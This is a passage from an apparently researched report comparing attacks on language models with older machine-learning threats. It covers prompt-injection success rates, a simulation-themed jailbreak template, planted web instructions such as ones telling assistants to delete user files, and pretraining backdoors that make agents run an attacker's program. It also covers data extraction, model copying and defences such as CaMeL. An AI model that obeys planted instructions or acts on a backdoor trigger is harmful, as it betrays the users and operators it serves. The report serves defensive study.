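| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two rates in the table are close, but the tasks, models and rules all changed, so the rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives a much higher rate, 12.7%, by counting sessions instead of individual attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks, in which a stranger plants text in a document, succeeded 27.1% of the time. Direct attacks, which come from a hostile user's own messages, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Some scenarios allowed only one kind of attack, but the gap was also large within the same category of harm. For leaks of confidential information,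 the rates were 29.8% for indirect attacks and 7.8% for direct ones.

In the later competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work. Unlike a stranger sending an email, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. But some attempts were clumsy ones by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average.

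Anyone could enter the competition, but skill mattered. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked on several models and scenarios with only small changes. For four of these templates, one person wrote all the attacks, and it was a different person each time. In the most successful template, the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

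People can use an attack template that they could not have invented themselves. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks discussed in online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, so a reader with no technical training could copy the most effective methods.

### Whether an attack carries over to another model

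An attacker can save money and avoid attention by testing attacks on a model they run themselves, but this helps only if the attacks also work on the target.

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model with openly available parameters, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong one, but someone attacking a weak model can save effort by reusing attacks that others developed against a strong one.

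The 2025 competition had the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. But Gasmi and colleagues found that attacks carried over between models only to a limited extent. Some of the difference may arise because the competitions tested attacks that had already worked on at least one of the models, whereas Gasmi and colleagues started with what people had posted. Participants in the later competition could also adapt a method from one model to another before submitting it, which would make attacks seem to carry over more often.

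### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

A low success rate may not protect a system from an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

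| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The first and last rows use the lowest and highest rates from the later competition. An attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success at 0.5%, and eight at 8.5%.

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent. Imagine that one message in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks a message at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance, because every attempt after the first repeats the same result. If he picks a new message at random each time, his chance is 63%. More generally, let *q* be the success rate of a particular message, which varies between messages and averages *p*. For an attacker who repeats one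 message,

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^n\big] \le 1-(1-p)^n$$

so the simple formula gives the most he can expect.

Real models fall between these extremes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. Resending the same text therefore helps an attacker, but less than sending a new one.

Some tasks are also much harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to succeed at least once in about 30 scenarios (80%). They succeeded in 13. Uneven effort across scenarios explains part of the shortfall, but the model probably also resisted some attacks much better than its average suggests. Operators should therefore test the actions they fear most instead of relying on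 an average for all of them.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts. In the competition, however, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group did not improve much over time. Some models began to fail more often after about 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good method and reused it.

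If an attacker sends one message to 100 companies that use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of working at each, it will work once on average. But the shared model links the outcomes, so the message may work at none of the companies or at many at once. For operators, this is more worrying than 100 unrelated small risks.

Each attempt also risks detection, even when it costs almost nothing to send. The provider may close the attacker's account, or the recipient may notice a series of strange emails. The count *n* includes only hostile inputs, so if an agent reads 1,000 ordinary messages a day, those messages do not add to it.

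### What people have planted on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Removing tutorials and news articles from the matches left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other services brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

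The next table shows what these instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI systems, for example by asking them to include a particular word | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
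| Improving the reputation of a person, product or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

About 78% of the instructions came from the sites' own operators. Many seem to want to keep AI companies from collecting their pages, so only those companies would see them as attackers. Because an attack can now be written in ordinary language, a website owner with no interest in crime can try to interfere with a stranger's AI system by adding a line to a page.

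Most of them copied that line. The instructions fell into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the total. Only 48 were instructions to favour a job candidate. People usually send CVs to employers instead of publishing them, so a web search is a poor way to count such instructions. In the hireEZ collection, about one CV in 1,400 contained an instruction.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the planted text 5,200 times by having 13 models summarise web pages. The models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time. That rate came from smaller models given the page as plain text, which removes clues such as the marks around a hidden comment. When the software preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. More than half of the instructions were in page headers, which browsers don't display and which reach a model only if the software passes them on.

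Google also looked for injections on the public web. According to SecurityWeek, it found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine tricks and helpful guidance, as well as some malicious attacks. A few pages contained instructions for any visiting assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google thought this unlikely to work. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the absolute increase may be small.

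Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint's researchers suspect organised tools because the same templates appear on several sites, though people copying a template from a forum would produce the same repetition.

These searches mostly catch unsophisticated attackers. Google and Khodayari et al. looked for known patterns, which a careful attacker can avoid, as the EchoLeak researchers did by wording their email as instructions to a person. Searches for phrases also miss altered images, and an archive of public pages doesn't include private email. The 13 attempts to steal data are therefore a minimum for the pages searched and provide little evidence about attacks by email.

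None of these counts shows that a planted instruction harmed anyone. The clearest public case of real misuse remains the takeover of the Remoteli.io bot. The lack of reported victims is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that no one was harmed than it would be for an attack people would easily notice, such as deleting files. In 34 of the later competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer hid it from the user, so a real victim of such an attack might not know to report it.

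## Poisoned data, leaked text, copied models and overload, before and after

Planted instructions and blurred logos are used to change a model's output while it is in use. Other attacks corrupt the training data, recover text from it, copy the model, eavesdrop on its customers or make it expensive to run. Few of these require the model to follow an attacker's instructions. If language models mostly face known threats, that should be clearest in these attacks.

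It makes sense to call a threat unchanged if the attacker uses the same method as before, with similar results. Its scale has changed if the method is the same but the cost or damage is very different. The attacker has a new route if he gets in or out at a point that classifiers did not have.

### Turning a spam filter against its owner

Spam filters learn from mail that strangers send, so an attacker can poison one without breaking in. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how to make SpamBayes, a popular free filter, useless. The attacker sends emails packed with ordinary words. The owner correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which then treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail.

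SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ is the number of spam messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ is the number of those that contain the word. $N_H$ and $N_H(w)$ are the same counts for legitimate mail. Suppose the owner has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, and 101 attack emails containing the word raise it to 0.83. The score of a common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages before the attack, rises only from 0.09 to 0.23, but a typical email contains many rarer words.

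With 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 messages, or 1%, the spam filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it. Nelson and colleagues admit that this percentage makes the attack look smaller than it was, because each attack email contained most of a dictionary. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails held six to seven times as many words as all the original mail together.

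### A sticker on a stop sign

A backdoor is harder to notice than a broken filter, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and added to its training data pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed limits. The network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On ordinary pictures its average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures. The team also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

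The backdoor partly survived when the team retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger sticker. The same sticker lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only 2.5 percentage points.

In this experiment the attacker trained the network and handed it to the victim. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considered a much weaker attacker, who adds a few examples to the training data and never touches the system. Anyone who publishes text on the web can now add examples to a language model's training data in the same way.

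### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. That would make large models fairly safe, since 0.1% of a very large collection is still a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

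A hundred poisoned documents didn't create a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have required about 155,000 such documents.

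The old spam filter helps to explain why more clean data may not dilute a backdoor. SpamBayes adjusts each word's score to allow for how often it has seen the word:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

*N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is a neutral starting score and *s* determines how slowly the score moves away from *x* as *N*(*w*) grows. If a made-up word occurs only in attack emails, $P_S(w)$ is 1. With *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, ten of these emails bring the score to 0.95, whether the training set holds ten thousand messages or ten million, because none of the other messages contain the word.

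A neural network is more complicated than this, and further clean training can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears. Souly and colleagues saw this in a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They think larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. In fine-tuning, they again found that the attack depended on the number of poisoned examples, with clean data ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

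An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has less of an advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on different shares *ε* of corrupted text with clean models of the same size. They measured the relative increase *Δ* in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts new text badly, and found approximately

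$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If the training objective changed smoothly with the poisoned share, *a* would normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data. Because this kind of damage depends on the poisoned share, an attacker would need more poison as training sets grow.

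### From a comment box to the training set

Developers discard most of what they collect, so publishing 250 documents doesn't ensure they end up in a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would survive filtering. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text and ran the pages through the filters used for an open training set.

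| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five rates gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data at that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which they could automate.

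This calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is. It counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, though moderators delete spam and some sites require an account. The test comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues planted were dozens of times longer. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor. Online adverts also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but they failed altogether because crawlers that save a page's text don't save the adverts.

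### Whether later training removes the poison

Rando and colleagues note that later stages of training can overwrite the effects of poisoned data from earlier stages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a folder name containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company might mention in a normal request.

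| Model size (parameters) | Success with a folder name | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. For the 92.7% figure, the average success rate per try could be as low as 8%, which is still alarming for an agent in daily use. The agents never issued the command on ordinary test requests and did about as well as clean models on ability tests, so normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

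Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as a technical note might, usually worked better than ones that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent. The plain prose also looked less like an attack. Hu and colleagues think the model learns the rule from such prose as if it were factual knowledge, and that clean training in how to use tools may not correct it.

Most of their experiments used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 in 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still issued the command occasionally when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training text, or about 500,000 tokens. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, which is a weakness of the study because developers normally give larger models more. The effect of size might therefore be different in practice.

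Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. They used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. After clean instruction tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. The model sizes in the two studies overlap, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that opinions about companies can come up in ordinary conversation, so later training may change them directly. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, later training can weaken the response to it only indirectly. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of poisoning.

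Poisoning a language model is the same threat as poisoning a spam filter, on a different scale. Strangers supplied the training text in both cases. But a poisoned filter loses its owner's mail, while a poisoned agent may run a stranger's program because of what it is connected to.

The scale also rules out an earlier remedy. Nelson and colleagues protected their filter by testing how each new message changed its accuracy and leaving out those that lowered it. A developer can't do this for billions of documents when, as Rando and colleagues point out, one training run can cost millions of dollars.

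### Training text that comes back out

Some models reveal their training data by repeating it. Natanzi and Tang say the risk is greatest for passages that are rare or occur many times in the data.

This problem predates the large Transformers. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied recurrent networks that predict the next character or word, as a phone keyboard does. They hid a random number in the training text and later checked how probable the model found it compared with all other numbers of the same form. They called the result the number's exposure:

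$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

|*R*| is the count of possible numbers, and the rank is 1 if the model finds the hidden number the most probable of all. For a nine-digit number there are a billion possibilities. Rank 1 gives an exposure of about 30, while a rank in the middle gives about 1, which means that the model has learned almost nothing about it. In a network trained on the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, the team recovered three real credit card or social security numbers, each in less than an hour.

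Production chatbots leak training data on a larger scale. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering like an assistant and produce text like a raw pretrained model, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, which they confirmed by finding long exact matches in a huge collection of web text. ChatGPT had rarely repeated its training data in normal conversation, so its training as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. These numbers describe the ChatGPT of 2023 and may not hold for current models.

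The difference from a classifier is mainly in the output. A label chosen from *k* possibilities carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. A spam filter's label therefore carries at most one bit, while a nine-digit number takes about 30, so an attacker has to reconstruct a memorised number from many answers. A model that generates text, whether a recurrent network or a Transformer, can output the whole number in one reply.

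Whether leaked text is a new threat therefore depends on what the language model replaced. Compared with older predictive text, the threat is the same but larger, since newer models are trained on far more text and people can question them freely. A company that replaces a classifier with a chatbot creates a new way for its training data to leak. If the chatbot also searches documents, those can leak too. Natanzi and Tang warn that preventing memorisation doesn't help when the search component lets a user retrieve files he has no right to see.

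### Was this document in the training set?

Membership inference exploits the fact that a model usually does better on examples it was trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error *L* on a record *x* and guesses that it was in the training set if

$$L(x) < \tau$$

for some threshold *τ* (tau). Reza Shokri and colleagues used a more elaborate version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained imitations of the target on similar data, so they knew which records each imitation had seen, and learned from those how a model responds to familiar records. On classifiers trained on shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for a model built with Google's service and 74% for one built with Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%.

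The attack works much less well on the pretraining data of language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Michael Duan and colleagues, found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most tests. Shokri's target models were trained repeatedly on a few thousand records, whereas a language model may be trained on each of its billions of documents only once or a few times, so each document leaves less of a trace.

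The question has also become vaguer. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that can describe the plot of Harry Potter. It may have been trained on the novels, or only on reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan discussions. It is unclear whether a passage was "in" the data if the data contained a near-identical copy, a long quotation or a paraphrase. Developers seldom publish their training data, and they may add newer text in later rounds of training, so a stated cut-off date doesn't rule out text published after it.

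Testing an attack properly requires documents that the model was definitely not trained on but that otherwise resemble its training data. Some researchers used texts published after the model's training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple programs could distinguish these texts from the training data better than the attacks could, without using the model at all, for instance by looking at dates mentioned in the text. The attacks may only have been detecting that some documents were newer.

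A convincing test would compare the model with one trained on everything except the document in question. Researchers did this routinely with small classifiers, but it is far too expensive for a large language model. The lack of working attacks is therefore weaker evidence of privacy than it would be for a thoroughly tested classifier.

For pretraining data, this threat is the same but usually less serious. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand patient records faces a situation closer to that of 2017, because the data set is small and bounded and the model may see each record several times.

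### Copying a model through its answers

A simple classifier can reveal all of its parameters through its normal interface. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). A logistic regression model returns a probability *p* for an input *x*, and

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chooses *x* and sees *p*, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and constant *b*. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. The team copied two models hosted by Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries. Returning only labels makes this harder but does not prevent it.

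Nobody can copy a large language model like this, because it has billions of parameters in many layers. But the last layer is an exception. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the model's final vector *h* by a matrix *W*:

$$z = W h$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *h* has only a few thousand numbers, so the lists of scores vary in only as many independent ways as *h* has numbers. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out the length of *h* and recover *W* apart from an unknown change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 doing this to two small OpenAI models. They estimated that doing the same to the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that the attack relied on. A single layer is of little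 use by itself. The weakness comes from the shape of the last layer, which other kinds of network share.

Copying what a model can do has proved more practical than copying its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation doesn't show how much the answers improved their models.

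Distillation also works on classifiers, but a student model learns very little from a label. A language model's answer may contain a full explanation or a working program, which the copier can use directly as training material, even for tasks they did not define in advance. Model copying is an old threat, but a useful imitation is now worth far more, even though an exact copy has become harder to make.

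People trying to copy a model ask it questions much like those of ordinary customers. It is mostly the number and pattern of the questions that reveal the copying, so copiers spread them over thousands of accounts.

### What an eavesdropper can learn

Encryption hides the content of internet traffic but not its size or timing. An eavesdropper can learn little from these when the system is a classifier, because the reply is a label of almost constant length and usually takes about the same time to compute whatever the input.

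Chatbots usually send their answers piece by piece as they write. The size of each encrypted packet reflects the length of the tokens in it, and the gaps between packets reflect how long the model took. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft trained a program to tell from these patterns alone whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. Across 28 language models, its average precision, a measure of how well it ranked conversations on the topic above the rest, was often above 98%.

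A real eavesdropper would be looking for very few conversations among many. If one in 10,000 concerns the topic, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that at this ratio, for many of the models, their program could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic without a false alarm. The eavesdropper must be able to watch the victim's connection, as an internet provider or a government can. Adding random padding or sending several tokens at once made the attack less effective, but nothing they tried stopped it completely.

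Response times can also reveal what other customers have written. The key and value vectors that attention uses for the beginning of a prompt stay the same whatever follows, because each position draws only on earlier ones. Providers save money by storing these vectors and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way, which also makes the second response faster. If customers share the store, one of them can send a guess at the beginning of another's prompt and tell from the delay whether it was right.

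*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), by Chenchen Gu and colleagues, found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared prompt caches between customers. The attacker has to guess a long stretch of text exactly, so the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for reading strangers' prompts. A provider can prevent the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but it then has to repeat some work.

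Long before this, eavesdroppers used packet sizes to recognise spoken phrases in encrypted internet calls. But for a company that used to run a classifier, this is a new way for text to leak. It results from how providers deliver and store the model's work. Attention makes it convenient to reuse the start of a prompt, though a recurrent model's running summary could be stored and shared in the same way.

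### Making the model write too much

An image classifier performs nearly the same calculation for every picture of a given size, so an attacker has to send a great many pictures to overload it. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues looked for inputs that take more energy to process. These inputs had little effect on image classifiers, but they made some language systems of the time use 10 to 200 times as much energy as usual, partly because the inputs broke into more tokens or led to longer outputs.

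A model that writes has to run once for every token it produces, and the input influences when it stops. For each new token, attention also computes a weight for every token before it. With a prompt of *m* tokens and an answer of *n*, one layer computes roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(m+t) = nm + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

weights while writing. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 20 tokens takes about 20,000 weights and one of 20,000 tokens takes about 220 million. The answer is a thousand times as long and needs nearly 11,000 times as many weights. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the length, so the total cost rises less steeply than this.

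Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives attackers another way to overload them. *OverThink* (2025), by Abhinav Kumar and colleagues, describes attacks that put unrelated puzzles into documents the model reads. The models used up to 46 times as many tokens on reasoning and could still answer the user's question correctly. Apart from the delay, a user who sees a correct answer has little reason to suspect an attack.

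Natanzi and Tang list such attacks among the threats to a system's availability, together with "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the owner's bill, and agents that get stuck in expensive loops of tool calls. The owner can limit the tokens per answer and the budget per task, but limits low enough to stop every attack would also cut off some legitimate work.

Overload is an old threat, but one request can now do damage that used to take many, because output has no fixed length. An attacker can also plant puzzles in a document that the model reads, which lets someone without an account run up the owner's bill. This closely resembles indirect prompt injection, even if the planted text never tells the model to do anything harmful.

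### The verdicts side by side

| Threat | Older system | Language model | Main cause of the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 101 emails make a spam filter useless | 250 documents plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Training on the open web; connections to tools | Changed scale |
| Leaked training text | Three secret numbers from a recurrent network | More than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200 | Free-text output and more training data | Changed scale; a new route where the model replaces a classifier |
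| Membership inference | Up to 94% median accuracy on shopping records | Barely better than guessing on pretraining data | Huge, overlapping data that the model reads only a few times | Same threat, usually weaker |
| Model copying | A whole simple model for several hundred queries | One layer, or an imitation trained on millions of answers | More parameters, and answers that can serve as training data | Changed scale |
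| Leaks from serving | Little to observe in a single label | Topics recognisable in encrypted traffic from 28 models | Streamed answers and shared stores | New route |
| Overload | Nearly constant cost per picture | Up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens | Output of variable length | Changed scale; a new route through documents |

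## Securing the model or limiting what it can do

Defenders can meet most of the older threats with older methods, such as checking where training data came from or limiting how many queries a customer can make. Against prompt injection, someone who runs a mail agent can try to make the model so hard to fool that attacks rarely succeed, or can assume that some attacks will succeed and design the system to limit the harm. Most operators will do some of both, but the two approaches compete because restricting an agent also keeps it from doing useful work.

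### Making attacks rare

Some recent models are hard to fool even when they can use all their tools. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, 0.5% of the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.

Filters can reduce the risk further with little loss of usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on two sets of test cases. On a selection of older cases, no attack worked even without a defence, because the model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, reduced this to 7.5% and kept a usefulness score of 90%. CaMeL, a system that limits what the agent can do, reduced it to 2.5%, but its usefulness score was only 27.5%.

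An operator could reasonably choose PromptArmor on these numbers. All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If so, three attacks got past PromptArmor and one got past CaMeL, a difference too small to show which is safer. The choice of filter also matters, since one based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, stopped as many attacks as PromptArmor but scored only 40% for usefulness.

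*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested defences against planted instructions disguised as ordinary material from the agent's field. Paraphrasing a document before the agent read it worked better than the filter Llama Guard 4 across three families of leading models, and it didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate requests. But a defence that halved the attack success rate on Claude Haiku could have no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, and no prompting-based defence removed the risk in finance. The main comparisons used 90 cases each, and a language model judged the results.

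Such rates are also a poor guide to how well a defence will withstand an attacker who studies it. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done at least this well in their inventors' own tests.

### A rule about privileges

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues for limiting what agents can do, because general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. It proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. Program code enforces this limit, so it holds however the attack is worded.

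David C recommends a simple version of the idea, which he takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should fall to those of that party. If *P*(*r*) is the set of actions that party *r* may take, an agent that has read text from parties $r_1$ to $r_n$ may take only the actions in

$$P(r_1) \cap P(r_2) \cap \dots \cap P(r_n)$$

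which are the actions open to every one of them.

Suppose a mail agent's owner may do anything with his mailbox and calendar, a colleague may see when he is free and send him messages, and a stranger may only send him messages. The agent starts with all the owner's permissions and, when it reads an email, loses any that the sender lacks. After it reads the colleague's email, it can still look up the owner's free hours and send him messages. After it reads the stranger's, it can only send the owner messages, which is enough to deliver a summary. An attacker who takes over a model gains at most the permissions that the system has and he lacks, so under this rule he gains none.

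The rule is stricter than it looks. Private text already in the prompt has to count as a privilege, because a model that follows a stranger's instructions could leak it through a link, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak demonstration. The rule also forbids some ordinary work, such as answering a stranger's question with information from the mailbox. A designer can make some of this work possible by giving the untrusted text to a separate model that has no privileges.

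### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the owner asks his agent to send his sister the time of Friday's dinner, which is in an email from the restaurant.

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the booking, extracts the time and sends it to the sister.
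2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the restaurant's email and stores it under a name, such as "booking". The privileged model never sees what the name stands for.
3. To extract the time, the program passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under another name.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each stored value came from and who may see it.
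5. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without the right to read it. If the call passes, the interpreter sends the message.

If the restaurant's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The program was also finished before the quarantined model read the email, so the email can't add a step. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong time or an insult, and the sister will receive it.

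The policy check in step 5 deals with a different danger. If the owner asks the agent to send a report to the person named in the email, the recipient comes from untrusted text, so an attacker can supply his own address without changing any step of the program.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and four other defences on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. It ran each defence with 15 openly available models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. Each defence faced 13,935 attacks with the same standard wording.

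| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

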